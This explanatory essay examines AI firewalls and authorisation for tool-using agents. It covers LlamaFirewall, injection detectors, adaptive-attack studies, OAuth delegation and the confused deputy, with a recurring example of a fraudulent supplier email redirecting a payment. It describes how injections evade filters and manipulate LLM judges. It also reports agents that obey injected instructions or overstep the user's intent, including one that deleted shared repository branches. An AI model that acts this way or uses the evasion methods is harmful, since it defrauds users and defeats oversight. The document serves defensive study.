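Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 to run inside the agent's loop. Developers choose which scanners to run on user messages, tool results and the agent's own output. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that Meta uses it in its own products. The public package was at version 1.0.3 in May 2026, and its download page, Meta's *LlamaFirewall*, lists the same main scanners as their paper.

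PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that inspects user prompts and tool results before they enter the model's context. It detects explicit attack techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, giving it a role without rules, or imitating the special formatting of its system messages. The previous version was also meant to catch subtler attempts to change an agent's goal. It raised too many false alarms, because whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the user wanted, and the classifier doesn't have that information. Meta therefore narrowed the new version's scope. The hostile email reads like a business letter and contains none of the usual attack phrases, so PromptGuard 2 might well let it through.

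AlignmentCheck inspects the agent's behaviour instead. After each action, a large language model receives the user's goal, a record of the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the action the agent has just chosen. It checks whether the action serves the goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate this with a travel-planning agent that reads a review site containing a hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to the attacker. PromptGuard 2 may detect the instruction and drop the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck can still stop the agent when it begins summarising chats instead of planning a trip.

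The hostile payment is a harder case because the clerk asked the assistant to pay the invoices that are due, and it is about to pay one of them. In its published prompt, Meta tells the checking model not to flag actions related to the user's goal, and to assume "when in doubt" that nothing is wrong. AlignmentCheck's input also excludes tool results, so it includes the email and the account number on file only if the assistant mentions them in its reasoning or tool calls. AlignmentCheck would probably allow the payment. The paper describes it as experimental.

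A third scanner, CodeShield, examines the code that agents write, without running it. In Meta's example, an agent copies an insecure database query from a popular web post, and CodeShield rejects the code until the agent uses a parameterised query. No attacker is involved, and the post contains no injection for PromptGuard 2 to detect. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* also describes scanners that apply regular expressions to inputs, plans or outputs, so even this AI firewall makes some decisions by fixed rules.

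Wang and colleagues distinguish stateless defences, which treat each piece of text separately, from stateful ones, which follow what the agent does over time. Packet filters and stateful firewalls differ in much the same way. PromptGuard 2 resembles a packet filter because it scores each message without its history, while AlignmentCheck keeps a history as a stateful firewall does. But a firewall's state table holds plain facts, such as whether a connection is open, while AlignmentCheck needs a model to interpret its history.

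### Fixed rules on tool calls

An AI firewall between the agent and its tools can receive structured tool calls rather than prose. A program can check the fields of these calls against fixed rules, so this kind of AI firewall works much like a network firewall.

*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a prototype for agents that operate a web browser. One component, the Origin Guard, intercepts each web request the agent tries to send. It checks whether the destination is on the task's list of trusted domains, and it checks the request's verb, which specifies whether to fetch, submit or delete something. If the user has only asked for a summary of a support ticket, the guard blocks requests to submit or delete, and no model takes part in that decision. The guard is fail-closed, meaning it blocks any request the policy doesn't permit, even if an attacker fully controls the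 agent's plan.

As with other allowlists, an attacker may be able to get past the Origin Guard by using an approved domain. Its verb rule also depends on how the system has classified the user's goal. The accounts assistant has permission to submit payments, so a rule that only distinguishes reading from writing would let the hostile payment through.

A more specific rule would stop it: *allow a payment only if its account number matches the one on file for that supplier*. The firewall looks up the record itself and compares only the two account numbers, so the wording of the email makes no difference. The rule would also block payments to a supplier that really had changed banks until staff updated the record, which is probably what the company wants.

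Fixed rules work less well on fields that contain ordinary writing. A rule can restrict who receives the assistant's replies, but it can't reliably detect whether a reply reveals too much. Someone also has to write the rules, and policy languages exist for this purpose.

### The differences, row by row

The table lists AI firewalls that evaluate text separately from those that apply fixed rules to tool calls, because the two kinds have little in common besides the name. The entries describe typical products, and most have exceptions.

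| | Network firewall | Web application firewall | AI firewall judging text | AI firewall with fixed tool-call rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object inspected** | Packets and connections | Web requests | Prompts, tool results, agent's reasoning and actions | Tool calls |
| **Language** | Formal grammar | Mostly formal grammar | Natural language | Formal grammar, apart from free-text fields |
| **Decision** | Deterministic | Mostly deterministic | Mostly probabilistic | Deterministic |
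| **Usual default** | Deny | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| **Context needed** | Addresses, ports, connection state | What the application accepts | User's task, source of the text | Permitted values, business records |
| **Cost in time** | Very small | Small | About 20 milliseconds to over a second | Small |
| **Can what it reads manipulate it?** | By forged headers | By disguised input | By wording, sometimes by instructions | Only by false values that satisfy the rule |

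**Object inspected.** The inner firewall inspects a payment as a series of packets going to the payment system, while a filter on tool calls inspects the same payment as a supplier, an amount and an account number. An AI firewall needs the readable content, so the company has to place it where the traffic isn't encrypted, for example inside the program that runs the agent.

A network firewall can find the port number in any valid packet because a formal grammar fixes where each field begins and what values it may hold. An AI firewall has to interpret natural language, which it can't parse with the same certainty, and even perfect comprehension wouldn't always be enough. For example, a supplier that has changed banks and an attacker who has taken over its mailbox could send exactly the same message, and a classifier that sees only the text can't tell which of them sent it.

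**Decision.** A probabilistic decision rests on an estimate, so it can be wrong even if it is consistent. A trained classifier may give the same email the same wrong score every time. A Cloudflare sales document, also titled *AI Security for Apps*, argues that AI is probabilistic and therefore needs "probabilistic security". That is reasonable for prompts, because nobody can write down every acceptable sentence, but not for AI in general. The rule on account numbers, for example, is deterministic and works however unpredictable the model behind it is.

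Network firewalls are usually default-deny, but Cloudflare's AI firewall lets a request continue to the model unless a rule blocks it. A request can therefore get through when a detector fails. According to Cloudflare's reference page for *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a score of 100 means Cloudflare didn't score the request, so a rule that blocks scores below 20 will let it through. While the product was in beta, Radwan and Deschamps described a two-second limit on each analysis, after which the firewall used only the results it already had. This keeps a slow detector from holding up the application, but some text may go unchecked. A company could add a rule to block unscored requests to its AI endpoints, if it can accept the occasional interruption.

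A packet filter can allow or block a packet using its header and a list of rules. An AI firewall that evaluates text ideally needs the user's task, the source of the text and the agent's earlier actions, but it seldom has all three. More context improves its accuracy, but also takes longer to process and gives an attacker more places to plant text.

The delay an AI firewall adds depends on which checks it runs. On a data-centre graphics processor, Chennabasappa and colleagues measured about 19 milliseconds for the smaller version of PromptGuard 2 and 92 for the larger, on passages of 512 tokens. CodeShield's first scan takes about 60 milliseconds, and if it raises a concern, a deeper scan takes around 300. AlignmentCheck is much slower because it runs a large model after every action. In one published example, two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. At that speed, a task with 20 actions would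 take roughly 17 to 30 seconds longer. Cloudflare runs its detectors in parallel, so the delay depends on the slowest one. Lan and Kaul save time by running a simple check for hidden text in the user's browser, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds, before they send anything to a large model.

**Can an attacker manipulate it through its input?** An attacker can give a network firewall false information by forging a packet's source address, but can't give it instructions, because the firewall doesn't treat a packet's content as instructions. Attackers can get past a web application firewall by encoding malicious input so that it no longer matches a rule, and past a text classifier by rewording an email until its score falls below the threshold.

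An AI firewall that uses a language model as its judge is itself vulnerable to prompt injection. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that manipulates both the agent and AlignmentCheck. They reduce the risk by withholding tool results from AlignmentCheck and scanning its input with PromptGuard 2, but the attacker's words can still reach AlignmentCheck if the agent repeats them in its reasoning. The paper notes that agents often explain their actions, and gives the example of one that says it is transferring money because a website told it to. A rule that compares account numbers can't be manipulated by prompt injection, so the attacker would have to get the record on file changed instead.

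## How well do AI firewalls stop attacks?

Tests of AI firewalls usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Published rates range from 0% to above 90%, sometimes for the same defence. Most of the variation comes from how hard the testers tried to beat the defence.

### A perfect score on a public benchmark

The strongest result in favour of AI firewalls comes from Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They put two filters between an agent and its tools. Both filters are ordinary language models working from a written instruction, so a company can add them without retraining anything. Each tool call goes through these steps:

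1. The agent writes a tool call, such as an email to a supplier.
2. The first filter, the Minimizer, receives the user's task, the tool's description and the contents of the call. It strips out private information that the task doesn't require.
3. The tool runs with whatever is left and returns a result.
4. The second filter, the Sanitizer, receives that result along with the user's task. It writes the result out again and omits anything that looks like an injected instruction.
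5. The agent reads only the rewritten version.

The test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives an agent simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks and hides hostile instructions in the results its tools return. When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 57.69% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the Sanitizer. Without attacks, the agent completed 74.09% of its tasks with the Sanitizer and 83.02% without it, though the margin of error on each figure is more than five points. Under attack, the Sanitizer raised task completion from 50.01% to 69.15%.

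Rewriting seems to be what keeps the agent useful. A conventional detector in the same test, which discards any result it flags, cut successful attacks to 7.95%, but the agent then finished only 41.49% of its ordinary tasks. The Minimizer turned out to be a poor addition. Using both filters stopped no more attacks than the Sanitizer alone and brought ordinary task success down to 58.41%, because the Minimizer removed details that the tasks needed. (CaMeL, a system that restricts how data may flow, also scored 0% in this comparison, with task success of 53.60%.)

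GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and newer models resist injections much better on their own, so the Sanitizer would add less today than the fall from 57.69% suggests. In the paper's own results, 16.33% of attacks still succeeded on Agent Security Bench, one of the four benchmarks on which Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security. They blame the scoring, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success even if the tool did nothing harmful.

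The benchmarks are flawed. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection, and when the agent could choose for itself, attack success without any defence fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so it failed the task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. These faults make agents look worse than they are. A more serious fault is that the attacks are old, rigid and easy to recognise, which makes defences look more effective than they are.

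Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore wrote a stronger attack in three stages and ran it on AgentDojo's chat tasks. The first stage used existing attacks, and none got past the Sanitizer. The second used subtler wording, and 12.5% succeeded. In the third, a language model with information about the defence revised the failed attacks over ten rounds, which added another 17.5%. In total, 30% of the attacks got past the Sanitizer, which had a perfect score on the standard test. The figure was 75.5% for PromptArmor, another published filter, which shares its name with the company that reported the Cowork flaw.

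The email to the accounts assistant could get past both filters. The Sanitizer would probably delete the sentence addressed to automated systems. But it might leave in the new account number, because the clerk has asked the assistant to deal with supplier mail, and such details are a normal part of that mail. The Minimizer wouldn't help either, since a payment needs an account number. Benchmarks seldom test cases like this. Wang and colleagues found that most of them use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely, which makes defences that discard any request in outside content look more effective than they are.

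### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to make a model break its rules). For each defence, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it, using automated methods and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

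The table compares how defences against injection perform in fixed and adaptive tests. The rows come from different models and tasks, so only the comparison within each row means much.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Source of the adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | Rewrites tool results | 0% | 30% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| PromptArmor | Finds injections and removes them | 0.47% | 75.5% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
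| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 0.95% | 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Add wording to the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |

Four of the 12 defences were stand-alone detectors, which are what most people mean by an AI firewall. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor. Against the fourth, PIGuard, they succeeded 71% of the time. Many of the successful attack texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of ordinary text.

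These attackers had advantages that a fraudster writing to the accounts assistant would lack. The automated attack received the detector's score after every try, and Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit its computing power. They defend this as normal practice in security research, where a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. These advantages don't fully explain the attackers' success, since the human participants succeeded in every scenario, often with little feedback. Some filters, including PromptGuard, are also free to download, so an attacker can test messages on a private copy and send only one that passes.

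Nasr and colleagues report that stacking several filters didn't solve the problem, because their attacks got past combinations too. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that filters help more when they rely on unrelated signals, since a text must then evade all of them at once. This is sound in principle, but classifiers trained on similar examples will miss some of the same attacks, and most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested were built in much the same way.

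One defence also held up against an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds while trying to make a model reveal secrets from its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, which examined each answer before the user received it, let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This was easier than filtering incoming mail because the check's developer could know exactly which secrets to look for, making the task closer to matching known text than to classifying prose.

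### Independent tests of 2026

Few attackers will run hundreds of rounds against one company, so it also matters how well detectors handle attacks that don't try to evade them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen openly available detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Liu ran the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, and collected the results. Nobody had tampered with these results, so any alarm was false. Liu then planted known attacks and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless results.

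At that setting, the best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo and all of those on τ-bench. The larger version of Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 69.4% on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench. PIGuard caught 95.1% on an older benchmark called BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, so its BIPIA score was a poor guide to how well it would protect an agent. Liu traced the gap to PIGuard's published training data, which contained more than a thousand examples from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs had trained its detector on documents and tool results with planted instructions, which resemble what an agent receives.

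False alarms varied even more. At its standard setting, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible score for an attack. Since one alarm can stop a task, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present, and version 2 of Protect AI's detector would have blocked 69.1%. PIGuard's frequent flagging may also explain some of its relative success against Nasr and colleagues, because a detector that flags so much will catch some attacks by chance. Horizon-Labs and PromptGuard 2 raised almost no false alarms on either benchmark.

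Liu's study tests only fixed attacks, so its detection rates are upper limits, and it leaves out commercial services. *BELLS-O* (2026) includes one, Lakera Guard. On two of its test sets, Lakera Guard detected 92% of the attacks and LLM Guard detected 52%, but both also flagged between 41% and 64% of the harmless prompts. PIGuard and PromptGuard detected under 7% of the attacks. Independent results cover two commercial filters, Lakera Guard and Model Armor, and neither set of results suggests that paying for a filter avoids the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

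Detectors do worst on specialised documents. Contracts and invoices, for example, are full of sentences that tell the reader what to do. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) reports a test of eleven detectors on legal contracts containing unauthorised instructions to an AI reviewer. None was usable. Some flagged nearly every contract, others flagged almost none, and no detector was better all round than a simple list of text patterns. Horizon-Labs's detector ranked attacks best, but it mostly responded to any edit to the contract, hostile or not.

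A very small test in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) suggests the same. PromptGuard 2 flagged all three texts that openly tried to override a model's instructions, and none of the 19 sets of test material without such wording. The samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but the pattern fits Meta's decision to focus PromptGuard 2 on explicit techniques.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

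OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that "AI firewalling", which places a classifier between the agent and the outside world, doesn't usually catch fully developed attacks. Real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, so detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context it needs. OpenAI gives the example of an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email, about a company restructuring, reads like routine office correspondence, and it worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing.

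OpenAI gives no detection rates for any firewall, so its assessment is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. The assessment agrees with the independent tests, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to criticize injection scanners unfairly, since it runs its own.

Anthropic's figures look much better, but several of them measure how well the model itself resists injections rather than what a separate filter would catch. For example, Anthropic reports that on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A company that put the same filter in front of a weaker model couldn't expect the same result.

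Tests of Anthropic's browser extension come closer to isolating the filter's effect. Against Anthropic's own adaptive attacker, Claude Opus 4.5 alone had an attack success rate of 8.0%. The original safeguards, including classifiers that scan web content, lowered this only to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic calls a rate of 1% a meaningful risk. Two filters of the same general design, from the same company and protecting the same model, therefore differed greatly in effectiveness. The improved set also changes how the model behaves after an alarm, so the improvement can't be credited to the classifiers alone.

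In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether the coding agent may take actions that the user previously had to approve. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user intended. These can happen without an attacker. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. The 83% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop attacks delivered by email.

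The 17% miss rate is also a rough figure because it comes from only 52 real examples, according to a summary by gu-log (2026). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The summary's other figures show the threshold trade-off in a working product. Auto mode's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. The complete system, which adds a second stage, wrongly flags only 0.4% but misses 17%. Anthropic gave up some detection so that developers would tolerate the tool. The complete system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, which are closer to what an attacker wants.

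Outside testers got a much worse result on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because some risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. The 17% figure comes from incidents at Anthropic and the 81% from cases meant to be difficult, so neither is the rate a typical user would see. Many people now depend on auto mode, which Anthropic made the standard setting on four of its subscription plans in August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

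### Why most alarms are false

A detection rate doesn't tell a company how many of its alerts will be real. That depends on how rare attacks are. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a large company's agents receive 10,000 emails a day, 5 of them hostile. Its filter detects 95% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- Hostile emails flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- Harmless emails flagged: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95
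- Share of alerts that are real: 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 99.95) ≈ 4.5%

Staff would get about 105 alerts a day, roughly 100 of them false, and the filter would still miss one hostile email every four days on average. Blocking flagged mail automatically would stop about 100 genuine messages a day. If a person reviewed each alert instead, they would learn that alerts are nearly always wrong. Anthropic saw a similar problem with Claude Code before it built auto mode. Users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw.

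Even a filter that caught all 5 hostile emails would raise the share of alerts that are real only to about 4.8%. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to around 0.05%, or one harmless email in 2,000. Current tests are too small to show whether any detector has a rate that low. Horizon-Labs's detector raised no false alarms on Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless results would have about an 18% chance of doing the same.

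### What repeated attempts do

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks, and any email it misses fools the agent. The attacker then has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. At two emails a day, an attacker would expect to beat this filter within a few weeks, even though it stops 95% of attacks.

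The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and when they aren't, it can overstate or understate the attacker's chances. Sending the same email again gains nothing if the classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Different emails can share a weakness that the filter detects well, and then they tend to fail together. But an attacker who learns from failures raises *p* with each attempt. The attacker writing to the accounts assistant asked for a confirmation by reply, which would reveal whether the attempt had worked. The company learns too, and may block a sender after the third suspicious message.

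Anthropic's two figures for Opus 4.7 provide a rough check of the formula. With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, the formula gives 9.5%, while the measured rate was 5–6%. The difference might mean that some test scenarios are hard to attack even with many attempts. It could equally be due to rounding, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would give just over 5%. Either way, the success rate over 100 attempts was more than fifty times the rate for a single email.

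If a filter and a resistant model fail independently, the share of attacks that get past both is the product of their failure rates. For example, if the filter misses 5% of attacks and the model obeys 1%, only 0.05% succeed. Independence is doubtful here, though, because a malicious email that reads like ordinary business correspondence is more likely than most attacks to get past both.

### Could a better filter give a guarantee?

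Filters will improve, and one might hope that a good enough one would eventually catch everything. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter can. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before the model does, and it makes four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise a company could use the filter as its model, and would then have to ask who checks the filter.
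- The filter's designers can put questions to the model while they build the filter, but the filter can't examine the model's internal workings.
- Harmless prompts are highly varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through, so it can't succeed by blocking everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can seal quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computing. Cryptographers generally believe that they exist, but nobody has proved it.

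Then, for any source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of hostile prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no filter of this kind can tell the hostile prompts from the harmless ones. A second theorem covers filters on a model's output. It holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but it concerns cases where judging whether the output is harmful is hard.

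The theorem shows that filters must fail for some models. It doesn't show that they must fail for GPT-6 Astra or Claude, or that the prompts that defeat filters look anything like today's attacks. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts, which exploited a flaw that people had regarded as only theoretical.

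That is a fair warning against promising that a filter is complete, but it has little bearing on everyday attacks. The hostile email to the accounts assistant is in plain English, and a filter can read it as easily as the assistant can. The filter fails because it lacks information that more computing wouldn't supply. The theorems also don't rule out simple checks. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and comparing an account number with the one on file is a very easy check.

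### What an imperfect filter is worth

AI firewalls can be useful even though they make mistakes, just as spam filters are. Nasr and colleagues write that detectors are easy to install and useful for blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

Much hostile mail is probably of that kind, because someone who sends the same injection to thousands of companies has little reason to study the filter at any one of them. The company in the example above receives about 1,800 hostile emails a year. If they were all crude, a detector that caught only 60% would keep nearly 1,100 of them from reaching an agent. A small classifier adds only a fraction of a second to each email. Liu's results suggest that several free detectors can catch that share with few false alarms, at least on tool results like those in the benchmarks. As with Cloudflare's product, a company can check the false alarm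 rate on its own mail before blocking anything.

The packaging supplier's attacker is different, with £8,400 to gain and good reason to keep rewriting the email until it passes. A filter still makes that attacker work harder and may raise an alert. But the company would be unwise to treat a clean score as evidence that the bank details are genuine. If it installed a filter and then let the assistant make payments above £10,000 without involving a member of staff, it would lose more than the filter saves.

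## Why does a valid identity not make an agent's action safe?

If the attacker's email gets past the filter and the assistant obeys it, the next control is the payment system's access check. This check correctly confirms that the request comes from the assistant and that the assistant is allowed to make payments of that size, so the £8,400 goes to the attacker.

Many services check access with OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application use someone's account in limited ways without knowing their password. An authorisation server issues a token, and the service that receives the token checks it. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, compares the authorisation server to a passport office and the service to a bouncer. A token for the payment system can establish:

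- which software is calling (the accounts assistant)
- for whom it is calling (the clerk who set the task)
- which service the token is for, known as its audience (the payment system)
- what the caller may do there, as a list of named permissions known as scopes (for example `payments:create`)

The recipient's account number is in the payment request, not in the token, so checking the token can't detect a wrong number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let that person contest it afterwards.

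### Acting as the clerk or for the clerk

The assistant's present token identifies the assistant but not the clerk. If the company wants its payment records to show both, it can use a procedure that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, standardised in January 2020:

1. The clerk signs in and starts the morning's work. The program that runs the assistant receives a token representing the clerk.
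2. The program sends this *subject token* to the authorisation server, along with an *actor token* representing the assistant. It names the payment system as the target and asks for the scope `payments:create`.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this clerk. The clerk's token can include a `may_act` entry that names the assistant as a permitted stand-in.
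4. The server issues a new token for the payment system. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.
5. The program attaches the new token to the payment request.

If the program leaves out the actor token in step 2, the result is *impersonation*. The new token contains only the clerk's identity (`sub` is the subject and `aud` the audience):

```
{ "sub": "clerk",
  "aud": "payment-system",
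  "scope": "payments:create" }
```

With both tokens, the server can issue a token for *delegation*, which adds the acting party:

```
{ "sub": "clerk",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-assistant" } }
```

Under impersonation, the payment system can't distinguish the assistant from the clerk. Its log shows the clerk sending £8,400 to an unfamiliar account, and an investigator may well suspect the clerk of fraud. The system would apply the clerk's limits to the assistant, so if the clerk may pay £50,000 without a second signature, the assistant may too, unless the token sets a lower limit. Delegation lets the system limit the assistant to £10,000 and record which of them took each action.

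The record is less useful when several agents share a task. If the assistant handed the payment to a second agent, the next token would nest one `act` entry inside another. The standard requires services to treat earlier actors as information only and consider just the current actor when deciding on access. The payment system therefore couldn't refuse a payment because an earlier entry showed that it came through an agent that reads outside mail. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal that is not yet a standard, that existing OAuth specifications represent delegated actors inconsistently and don't classify what kind of actor each one is. A service therefore can't rely on a token to show that the caller is an AI agent.

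Either way, the hostile payment goes through. Delegation only gives the company a better record of it.

### Norm Hardy's compiler

Long before language models existed, programs with valid authority did damage on behalf of people who lacked it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

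Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect statistics on which language features people used, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory, SYSX. That directory held the statistics file, but it also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. One customer learned the name BILL and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to BILL and let it overwrite the billing records.

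Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Blocking the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The code was correct until Tymshare granted the licence. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, but no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use. A compiler using the customer's authority would have failed to open BILL, as it should. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and not all authority concerned files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, references that identify a resource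 and carry the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for BILL without already having one.

The assistant has the same weakness as the compiler. Its token permits payments in general, and the account number arrives separately, from anyone who can persuade the assistant to use it. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, traces the confused deputy to this separation between naming a resource and having permission to use it.

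### Which remedies still work

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because, he argues, they can't be fixed the way a classical confused deputy can. Hardy's two remedies are a fair test of that claim.

Switching hats works badly if the model does the switching. The compiler's programmer knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the customer's output, and could choose the right hat for each. The assistant has no such lines, so the model would have to work out whether a payment rests on the clerk's authority or only on a supplier's email, and the email is part of the text it would use to decide. Code outside the model could switch hats instead, for example by withdrawing the payment token as soon as the mailbox tool returns outside mail. This would apply the rule from Willison and Bista, and would make the assistant less useful in the same way.

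Hardy's second remedy works better. If the payment tool accepts only a reference to a supplier's record, which the payment system converts into the account on file, the assistant can't enter the attacker's account number, even if the email has completely misled it. But the assistant would still hold references for a few hundred suppliers, and an email could cause it to pay the wrong one, or the right one twice. The compiler wouldn't have made that kind of mistake, because its code fixed the purpose of each capability in advance.

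David C seems right that no known remedy reliably stops the model from being confused, but he seems too pessimistic about the system around it, because some old remedies still limit the harm that confusion can cause. His own advice allows for this, since he recommends fixed safeguards outside the model. He adds that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Permission to email Alice

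A company can decide exactly what an agent may do, but part of that decision can be lost before it reaches the service that should enforce it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system correctly records the permitted content and recipient in a policy, but then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service receives only this credential, without the limits on content and recipient.

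If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service checks that the credential is genuine and covers sending mail. Both checks pass. Better authentication wouldn't help, because the service doesn't receive the restriction to Alice.

Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this system violates:

*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. *E*(*M*(*P*)) is every effect those controls would allow. The function *α* translates these effects into the policy's terms, so that a network request becomes "send summary to Bob". ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition requires that the controls allow only what the policy permits.

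The condition covers everything the controls would allow, including actions the agent never takes. An agent that emails only Alice for a year still has a credential that violates the condition. Controls may be stricter than the policy, although this blocks some useful work, but they may not be looser.

For the accounts assistant, the two sides look like this:

| | Payments included |
|---|---|
| **Company's policy** | Each invoice that is due, once, to the account on file |
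| **Effects the controls allow** | Any payment up to £10,000, to any account |

The hostile £8,400 payment is in the second row but not the first. The rule that compares account numbers would remove it. The agent could still pay the correct supplier twice for the same invoice, so the controls would also need to check earlier payments.

A program can check the condition automatically, but only under demanding assumptions. The policy and the description of each tool's effects must be written in a restricted formal language, the translation *α* must not miss any effect, and the agent must have no way around the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts" that would list the resources a tool may use, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. They propose this as a design direction and don't test it. The contracts could easily go out of date. A tool might begin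 forwarding data to another company without changing its name or inputs, and a check against the old contract would then approve something the user never permitted.

A policy can also satisfy the condition without being sensible. If the company's policy were to pay suppliers at the account given in their latest email, the fraudulent payment would comply with it.

### Limits that no single token can keep

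A token can also be valid after the authority behind it has run out. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user receives two items. To prevent this, the system has to check the shared limit and reserve part of it in one indivisible step before either agent buys anything.

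Retries cause the same problem. If a payment request times out, the money may or may not have moved. Ordinary software can repeat the request with the same identifier, so the payment system recognises the duplicate. An agent might form a new plan instead. For example, the assistant could resubmit a genuine £8,400 payment as two payments of £4,200, and neither would match the original.

### Should an agent have its own identity?

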